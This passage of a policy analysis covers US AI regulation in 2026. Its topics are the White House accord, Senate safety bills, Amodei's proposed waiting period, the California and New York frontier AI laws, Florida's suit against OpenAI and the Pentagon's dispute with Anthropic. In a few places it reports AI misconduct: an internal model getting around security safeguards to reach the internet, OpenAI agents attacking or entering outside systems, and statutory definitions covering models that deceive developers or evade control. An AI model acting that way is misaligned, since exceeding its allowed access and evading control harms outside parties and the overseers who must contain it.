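| Who writes the rules | Each company, with shared standards to follow | FINRA, generally with the SEC's approval |
| Who checks | An auditor that the company hires | FINRA's own examiners |
| What happens after a breach | Nothing specified | Fines, suspension or expulsion from the industry |
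| What the public sees | Whatever the company releases | A searchable record of brokers' disciplinary history |

An AI body like this would provide most of what the accord lacks. A lab couldn't choose a lenient auditor, and a competitor couldn't gain an advantage by staying out. The body could also pay well enough to hire people who understand the models, which NIST's testing centre struggles to do on its budget.

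The draft order has stalled. The administration openly prefers cooperation to regulation, which gives it a reason to hesitate. The order also faces a legal problem, because FINRA's power over brokers rests on acts of Congress, which an executive order can't replace. Without a statute, the order could at most invite companies to join or tell federal agencies to favour members when they buy AI.

The comparison with finance has limits too. FINRA has thousands of member firms, so it can expel one without much effect on its budget or the market. An AI body might have six or seven important members that pay most of its costs and employ most of the experts. Those members would also write rules for smaller rivals and open-weight developers, who might reasonably suspect that the rules were meant to keep them out. The main safeguard against this is government approval of each rule, which requires a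 supervising agency with enough technical staff to know when the industry is wrong.

### Deadlines in December

The accord had no dates in it. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) says also includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, met the six signatories on 3 December and agreed some. (SpaceX now appears on the list in place of xAI.)

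By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The White House says the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review compliance, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

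This is progress, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. The meeting also gave officials a role in following up on the accord, although they still have no power to enforce it. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

The new wording also makes the auditor's job less clear. The White House now says the auditor will "monitor model safety", which is a far bigger task than checking whether a company's controls operate as intended. The order of the deadlines is also odd, because companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need to have any minimum standards for the auditors to check.

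## Bills in Congress to require safety reviews and slow development

The six companies in the accord can miss their December and January deadlines without breaking any law. Congress could turn such promises into legal duties for every developer. By mid-September 2026, its members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow, as Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. None of the main safety bills has become law.

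### What the bills would require

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wants to create an AI Safety Board. A developer would have to provide access to a new model 45 days before releasing it, and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat. The June executive order allows the government up to 30 days with a model, and only if the developer volunteers.

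Much would depend on what counts as a release. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies about two weeks before its public launch. If only a public launch counted, outside companies could use a model while the board was still examining it.

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a tougher bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. As introduced, it covers any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as Biden's 2023 order. The Department of Energy would run a testing programme, and developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. The bill would ban companies from deploying a covered system without complying and fine violators at least $1 million a day. A company trying to raise $30 billion could probably afford the minimum fine of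 $365 million a year, so the ban matters more than the fine.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, is more concerned with systems that are already running. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that his proposal is formally called the AI Emergency Button Act. A kill switch, which shuts a system down in an emergency, is most useful when the developer runs the model on its own computers and is of little use against an open-weight model.

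A group of senators has also been negotiating a broader bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would put AI companies under a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also override state AI laws.

### How single senators blocked two bills

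Kennedy and Warner both tried to pass their bills by unanimous consent, a procedure in which a bill passes immediately, without a recorded vote, unless a senator objects. The Senate handles much of its routine business this way, but the procedure is poorly suited to contentious bills.

Kennedy tried to pass his AI "kill switch" bill on 16 September, but Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected, as Touchberry (2026) reported in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*. Paul wanted senators to understand AI regulation better before they acted, and Bolt (2026) defended this position in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*. Paul's objection had some merit, because Kennedy had planned to introduce the bill that same day.

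Warner planned to make a similar request on 24 September, according to *Warner says AI safety can't wait* (Belmore, 2026). A week later, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported that a Republican had blocked it. The Senate did pass two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the federal tax agency.

An objection doesn't defeat a bill, and it is weak evidence of how many senators would vote for it. The bill returns to the ordinary route, which requires floor time, largely controlled by the majority leader, and usually 60 votes to end debate. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote in mid-September. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill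 on Wednesday*, found no timetable for Hawley's bill, Kennedy's, or a proposal by Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence.

The negotiated bill also stalled. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce it the following week. A day later, in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026), Gold described a split over how far the bill should go but still considered it the most likely route to action that year. By 16 September, the window to act before the midterm elections was "essentially shut", according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*.

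### The call to pace development

Most of these bills are about whether a particular model is safe, but some people in the industry are more worried about the speed of development. AI already helps build the next generation of AI. If each generation speeds up the work on its successor, developers may not have time to understand one model before the next arrives. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which models build better models without human guidance.

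In July 2026, employees of frontier labs published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It launched on 28 July with 1,134 signatures (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. The signers include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

The letter's signers want the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that a slowdown would need, but they don't ask for a slowdown itself. They argue that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to coordinate a slowdown. One signer, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that labs should start designing these tools before the government gets involved.

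Dario Amodei made a more specific proposal on 12 September, asking for outside evaluators inside the labs, joint control of the pace by democratic governments and industry, and coordination with China. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed within hours, as did Elon Musk, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

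Under this plan, a company would assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or private testers they license, would check models for biological, cyber and other national security dangers, and for the risk that people lose control of them. Outside evaluators would work inside the labs with the same access as employees, much as bank examiners work inside banks. Companies would have to wait before using a new model to improve the next one. An agency could stop a company from training or deploying a model if its safeguards were inadequate for its capabilities.

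In *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Parekh (2026) describes the blocking powers as close to "a license to train", which seems right. None of the Senate proposals described above clearly applies that early in development. Amodei also wants these decisions to follow a defined administrative process so that they are not arbitrary or secret. Anthropic has a particular reason to ask for this after the sudden order that took Fable 5 offline.

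The plan goes well beyond what Anthropic asked for in June. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* mainly proposed that developers publish test results and regular risk reports and engage an independent evaluator. The Decoder reports that developers would also have had to report serious security incidents to an agency within 15 days. Unlike the White House accord, the June framework included a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, so that a lab couldn't pick the most lenient one.

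| Proposal | Developers covered | Trigger | Decision-maker | Main powers or penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner | Developers of new AI models | A planned release or a safety incident | AI Safety Board | Access 45 days before release; incident reports |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Those that use more than 10^26 operations to train a system | Deployment | Department of Energy | Compulsory testing; at least $1 million a day for violations |
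| Senate negotiators' draft | AI companies | Release of an unsafe model | Federal government | Power to block the model; duty of care |
| Amodei | Companies at or near the frontier | Start of training, internal use or release | An agency, with licensed testers | Power to block training or release; waiting period |

The 10^26-operation threshold is the easiest of these to apply, because a developer can count operations before it finishes training a model. But it will miss a growing number of dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. Anthropic expects dangerous models to need less compute over time, according to The Decoder. Capability thresholds avoid this problem, but they require good tests that developers can't game.

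Amodei had also considered limiting the compute that labs spend on capabilities research. Parekh reports that Amodei now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer.

OpenAI's leaders have moved in a similar direction, but without legislation. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September the company delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed evolving limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. According to Parekh, their essay gives the government no role in enforcing those limits.

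### How the waiting period would work

Suppose that a lab finishes training a model on 1 March 2027. Under a 60-day wait, the lab could not use the model to improve the capabilities of future models until 30 April. A 90-day wait would last until 30 May. Anthropic's voluntary wait lasts 14 days, so it would end on 15 March.

In Anthropic's version, safety and security staff can use B from the first day, while capability researchers have to carry on with A. This lets the safety and security staff study B's behaviour, or use it to look for weaknesses in the lab's own systems, before B starts to speed up work on its successor.

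The wait restricts research but doesn't by itself stop the lab from selling B. If B passed its other tests, customers could have it on 1 April, a month before the lab's own capability researchers. Congress would then have to decide whether a rival lab could buy access and use B for its research during April. It would also need a rule for unfinished models. If the wait starts only when training ends, a lab could get much of the benefit by using a nearly finished version of B in February.

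A 60-day wait delays the lab's research by less than 60 days because its researchers keep working with model A while they wait for model B. If B made research 25% faster than A, the work that took 60 days with A would have taken 48 days with B, so the lab would lose 12 days. If B doubled the speed of research, the lab would lose 30 days. The wait slows research most when each model is a large improvement over the last, which is the situation Amodei fears.

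Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate the cumulative effect. They found that a 60-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI, in the industry's older sense of the word) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. Both fall short of the "extra year or two" whose benefits Amodei had described in September. The exact figures depend on the forecasting model's assumptions, but the basic reason for the shortfall is hard to avoid: researchers would still have a model only slightly behind the newest one.

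### Objections to Amodei's plan

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. The critics have little in common, and some want much stricter rules.

In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or shaping the rules for its own benefit. The November plan is open to the same suspicion. Anthropic had just gone public, and its investors would gain if compliance costs kept out smaller rivals. On-site evaluators and repeated risk assessments are a heavier burden for a challenger with little revenue, and the rules would start to apply to it just as it got close enough to the frontier to compete.

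However, the plan leaves small developers alone until they get that close, and it would let the government veto Anthropic's own training runs. Amodei also doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits, though a company trying to capture its regulator would presumably want that protection. The waiting period would probably hurt the leading lab most, since a lab that is catching up may not have a model that advances the frontier.

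Karpf (2026) raises a related objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* but draws a different conclusion. Karpf thinks regulation is necessary but that the company winning the race shouldn't set its pace. Amodei's plan doesn't fully address this objection, which applies even if the company has good intentions. Congress could treat the plan as one submission among many and have people with no stake in the labs write the thresholds.

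The objection about China is harder to answer. Amodei writes that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of their Chinese competitors. If Chinese labs lost no time, a delay of 126 days would use up roughly one to two thirds of that lead. Chinese developers could ignore the American rules, and American inspectors could not check their work.

Warner argued in PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026) that the United States can have stronger safeguards without losing the race. Amodei would combine the slowdown with tighter export controls on chips and safety talks with China. He rejects a complete pause partly because it might let an authoritarian state develop advanced AI first. His plan would therefore give up some of the American lead and rely on other policies to protect the rest. If those policies failed, the same 60-day wait would be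 much more damaging. Congress could let an agency shorten the wait when the lead narrowed, but labs would then have a reason to keep claiming that it was narrowing.

The government may also lack the expertise to use these powers well. Its testing centre is small and has struggled to keep a director. An agency with too few specialists might block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one, and it would depend on the labs to explain the evidence. Paul's call to understand the subject first is strongest here, because a bad decision about training could delay useful research for months.

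Amodei's plan partly gets around the staff shortage by licensing private testers and placing evaluators inside the labs. Hawley and Blumenthal would use the Energy Department, which already has scientists and supercomputers. Either approach would still need officials who could tell when a tester was wrong. But the government has already restricted models without that expertise. A law with published criteria and a right of appeal would at least make mistakes easier to correct, and Congress could fund more staff in the same bill.

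Other critics think the plan barely slows anything down. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. At first he took the September essay as an offer to slow to 50 km/h, though he thinks the driver ought to stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, he revised the figure to 85 km/h. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities. Six waits would total 84 days, and even that overstates the delay because work continues with older models.

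Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and says the period may grow. Anthropic has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its filters for misuse, and is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

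The critics are right about the waiting period on its own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic chose a much shorter wait than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for the industry, and attributes the gap to competitive and investor pressure. That supports the case for a law, since even a company that wants to slow down evidently won't slow down as much alone as it would alongside its rivals. The power to block training could delay development much longer than the waiting period, but its effect would depend on thresholds that nobody has written yet.

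### What the midterm elections changed

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November 2026. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), published on 17 November, gives them 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44, though its count omits a few seats. The law firm says that candidates from both parties campaigned on AI, especially job losses, electricity bills near data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Voters concerned about these issues want action on AI, but they do not necessarily want to slow frontier research.

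Republicans control both chambers until the new members take their seats in January 2027, and any bills that haven't passed by then will lapse. Given the objections in September, a separate AI safety bill has almost no chance of passing before then. Negotiators might attach a narrow measure, such as a reporting requirement, to a defence or spending bill that Congress has to pass.

From January, Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor. Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation, and some senators want a special committee on AI, according to Parekh. But the Democrats' 55 Senate votes are five short of the 60 usually needed to end debate. Trump can also veto any bill that passes. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so on WilmerHale's count Democrats would need the support of 34 House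 Republicans and 12 Senate Republicans.

Hawley and Kennedy have shown that some Republicans will support binding rules, and Trump's own accord leaves open the possibility that its measures might eventually become law. Incident reporting, outside audits and more money for the testing centre therefore look possible in 2027. A compulsory waiting period or a power to block training looks unlikely while Trump is president, unless a serious accident changes Republicans' minds.

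Congressional committees can investigate without the president's signature. WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on chip exports, the independence of the federal testing centre, and how companies test their models before release. The unpublished testing framework is an obvious document to demand. The firm also advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators. Although there is no penalty for breaking the White House accord, it can be a crime for a company to knowingly lie to a congressional committee about its safety checks.

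## State AI laws and the attempt to override them

While bills on AI safety stalled in Congress, California and New York passed their own. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the two laws as a state-led approach to regulation that fills the gap left by Congress. The Trump administration sees laws like these as an obstacle and has been trying to override them.

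### What the two laws require

Both laws apply to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The New York law covers any such model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state, so it can apply to a lab based in San Francisco.

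Outsiders can't easily tell which companies the laws cover, because developers often don't publish how much compute they use. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) found that, as of 26 January, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI was the only large one. A lab below the compute threshold has no obligations under either law, however capable its models are. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions.

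California requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights, according to the full text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). With each new frontier model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months or so, it must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

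A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

Neither law sets a safety standard. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis of SB 53 that developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. But a large developer can face a fine for breaking its own framework, which makes its published promises enforceable, unlike those in the White House accord. However, a vague framework is easier to follow than a precise one, and a company can rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

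| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
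| Who can sue for the penalty | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| First public summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 |

The maximum fines are small. California can fine at most $1 million per violation, whereas the bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would impose fines of at least $1 million a day.

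SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. CalMatters (2025) reported that the protections cover staff at companies such as Google or OpenAI who assess how likely such incidents are. A large developer must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns, and must normally share them with its officers and directors every quarter. These requirements could help in a case like one The New York Times described, in which OpenAI executives reportedly dismissed internal warnings. The RAISE Act has no equivalent section.

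New York has had nothing to enforce yet. In California, the public can't see most of what companies have told the state, because incident reports are exempt from the public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must produce annual anonymised summaries from 1 January 2027, which should give the first official indication of how many incidents companies have reported.

The number of "critical safety incidents" may be surprisingly low because both laws define the term narrowly, in the same words. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. Other harm counts only if a catastrophic risk has come about. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, and the deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it.

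In September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic model behaviour, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm. Under these definitions, companies probably wouldn't have to report most of them.

### Three ways to override a state law

An executive order can't cancel a state statute, so the federal government would need an act of Congress or a court ruling to override SB 53, or enough financial pressure to make California back down. The administration and its allies have tried all three against state AI laws.

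Congress made the first attempt to override state AI laws in May 2025, when the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most of them as part of a large budget bill. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. It would have stopped the states from acting and put no federal rules in place.

Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains that the order directs agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". New York Governor Kathy Hochul still signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

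The order set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considers onerous. But Congress decides what federal grants are for, so a state can sue if an agency adds a condition that Congress didn't authorise.

The task force has a difficult job because there is no general federal AI law for a state law to contradict. Its lawyers therefore have to argue that a state law violates the Constitution, for instance by restricting free speech or burdening trade between states, or that it conflicts with a federal law on another subject.

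By early June 2026, the Justice Department had become a party to xAI's lawsuit against Colorado (Pillsbury, 2026). Colorado's law deals with algorithmic discrimination, such as an AI system unfairly rejecting people for jobs or loans. Striking down that law would leave SB 53 and the RAISE Act in force, but a ruling on what a state can make AI companies disclose might help later challenges to them.

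Preemption returned to Congress in a different form in 2026. Pillsbury describes a bipartisan discussion draft from early June that would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override certain state laws. The Senate negotiators' draft, which would also override state laws, stalled in September, and neither draft has become law. Both would at least replace the state rules with federal ones, and a time limit would let the states act again if the federal rules turned out badly.

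After the Democrats' victories in November, WilmerHale expects a "dramatic uptick" in state and federal legislation. Democrats also won most of the governors' races. Supporters of preemption will probably have to offer stricter federal rules than they would have needed to in 2025.

### Do the state laws conflict?

The December order's warning about "50 discordant" state standards is reasonable, since a developer releases the same model across the whole country and can't sensibly build a separate version for each state. Incident reporting is a good test of whether today's frontier laws are in fact discordant, because it is where New York's RAISE Act and California's law differ most visibly. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, lists the 72-hour reporting rule among the Act's marked departures from California's law.

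Suppose a developer discovers at noon on Monday, 1 March 2027 that one of its models has deceived staff in a way that counts as a critical safety incident, but nobody is in immediate danger. The developer must report it to New York by noon on Thursday, 4 March, and to California by 16 March. Both states require the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer can comply with both laws by sending the same report to both offices by noon on Thursday.

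New York's reporting period may start slightly earlier, because it begins when the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The company might therefore have to report before the facts are clear, but both states let it amend its report afterwards.

The overlap between the RAISE Act and SB 53 is therefore duplication rather than conflict. Under the RAISE Act text published by the New York State Senate, a large developer also can't operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the new office's costs. A privately held company has to list everyone who owns at least 5% of it. These filings are extra paperwork, but nothing in SB 53 prevents a company from complying.

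The two laws have also become more alike. Hochul had complained that the original RAISE Act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says this may make it easier for large developers to comply in several states. Governor Gavin Newsom had presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York largely followed it.

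A better argument for a national standard is that the strictest state sets the rules for everyone. A company in San Francisco will in practice work to New York's deadline, although Californians have no vote in New York. Another is that state laws could diverge. New York's financial regulator has broad power to write new rules, California may revise its definitions, and other states may not copy either of them. California's legislature evidently sees some value in uniformity, because SB 53 itself overrides any city or county rules, adopted from 2025 onwards, on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

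Both laws also offer a way to reduce the duplication. Each lets state officials accept compliance with a federal reporting standard instead of the state's own, if the federal one is at least substantially equivalent. A federal guidance document can qualify, so the administration could give developers a single reporting standard without a new law or a lawsuit if it were willing to publish one that was strict enough, though New York would still want copies of the reports.

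The main argument for keeping the state laws is that nothing binding would replace them. The June 2026 testing order is voluntary, and the White House accord has no penalties. If Congress overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act without passing its own requirements, the labs would lose their only binding rules written specifically for catastrophic risk. I think Congress should therefore write the national standard before it overrides the state laws. It could also make the federal rules a minimum that states can add to, although that would give up some of the uniformity companies want.

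### Florida's request to halt development at OpenAI

States can also act against AI companies without an AI-specific law. In June 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman under the state's ban on deceptive and unfair trade practices, and for negligence and public nuisance. His office also mentioned a separate criminal investigation, which began after prosecutors read ChatGPT's conversations with the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in 2025.

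Florida's original lawsuit against OpenAI was mainly about consumers and children. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, lists the state's requests, which include stopping OpenAI from presenting ChatGPT as safe and from collecting minors' data without parental consent.

OpenAI moved the case to federal court, where it came before Judge Aileen Cannon, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). In September, the case went back to state court because the federal court lacked jurisdiction, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). Some of the state's claims rely on violations of a federal law, but the court found that this did not give it jurisdiction and that "complete preemption" did not apply. Under that rare doctrine, federal law takes over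 a subject so thoroughly that a state claim becomes a federal one. The ruling decided only which court would hear the case, so OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal law blocks some of the claims.

On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that applies while a case is in progress. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the injunction would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT, and prevent the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. In the motion, Uthmeier cited as evidence a series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents had attacked or entered outside systems.

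In its motion, Florida made clever use of the industry's own calls for a slowdown, arguing that OpenAI's leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast." But Altman had supported slowing down together with other companies, and the injunction would bind only OpenAI. A company spokesperson told Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, that OpenAI wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". By then, OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

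No ruling on the request seems to have been reported by early December. To get a temporary injunction, a state normally has to show that it is likely to win and that waiting would cause serious harm. Uthmeier's requests about children and misleading safety claims fit the lawsuit well. The request to halt development goes much further, because the judge would have to connect the training of future models to the deception of consumers in Florida and then decide what counts as an independent guardrail.

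Even a strong preemption law might not prevent cases like this one. Consumer protection and negligence law apply to every business, so a federal law that overrode only AI-specific statutes would leave those laws in force. WilmerHale advises AI companies to assess their legal exposure in the states that have just elected new attorneys general.

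## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use

The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its last two limits on military use of its Claude models. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the history in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). From March 2025 they also had Claude Gov, a version for national security users. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 Claude was still the only frontier model running on classified military networks.

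### The "any lawful use" clause

Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets without a person deciding. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a wider Pentagon platform, officials asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

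In a memorandum on 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, made the request a requirement for every supplier by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in all Pentagon contracts for AI services. Under such a clause, a supplier can't forbid uses that the law allows.

Anthropic argued that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". American agencies have bought location data from commercial brokers, for example, and no office has enough staff to read it all, but a model could turn it into a file on each person. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was more practical, as it didn't think Claude was reliable enough given the harm a mistake would cause.

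The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, so the dispute was mostly about who would have the final say. It became more concrete after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad, which press reports identified as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, wrote that this raised "material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that it was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

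Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

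On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

Michael afterwards wrote a four-page risk memorandum, dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal finding on 3 March. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by the start of September. (The appeals court dates that order to 6 March.) Negotiations were still under way on 4 March, when Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract wording and said "I think we are very close here".

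### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had used two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explained that only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review a designation under the newer law, but that as an appeals court it generally can't be the first to hear Anthropic's other complaints. Those went to Lin in San Francisco.

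| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who can use it | The secretary of war | The head of an agency |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct counts | Sabotage, malicious functions or other ways to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other ways to "manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | Lin struck down the designation on 27 August 2026 | The D.C. Circuit upheld it on 25 September 2026 |

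Congress wrote the 2010 law because it feared counterfeit parts and malicious code in defence systems. Lin held that Anthropic was not the kind of adversary the law describes, since the company had argued openly over a contract and nobody had a concrete reason to expect covert sabotage. Hegseth also skipped required steps. He never told Congress which milder measures he had considered. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, although Pentagon rules assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors having any dealings with Anthropic.

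Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment, which bars officials from punishing people or companies for what they say. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the measures, and the government could then try to prove it would have taken them anyway. Lin's ruling lists strong evidence for Anthropic. The usage limits had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk. Michael's memorandum gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown, and Hegseth's announcement accused the company of "arrogance". Lin set the designation aside and blocked the wider bans, but left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic.

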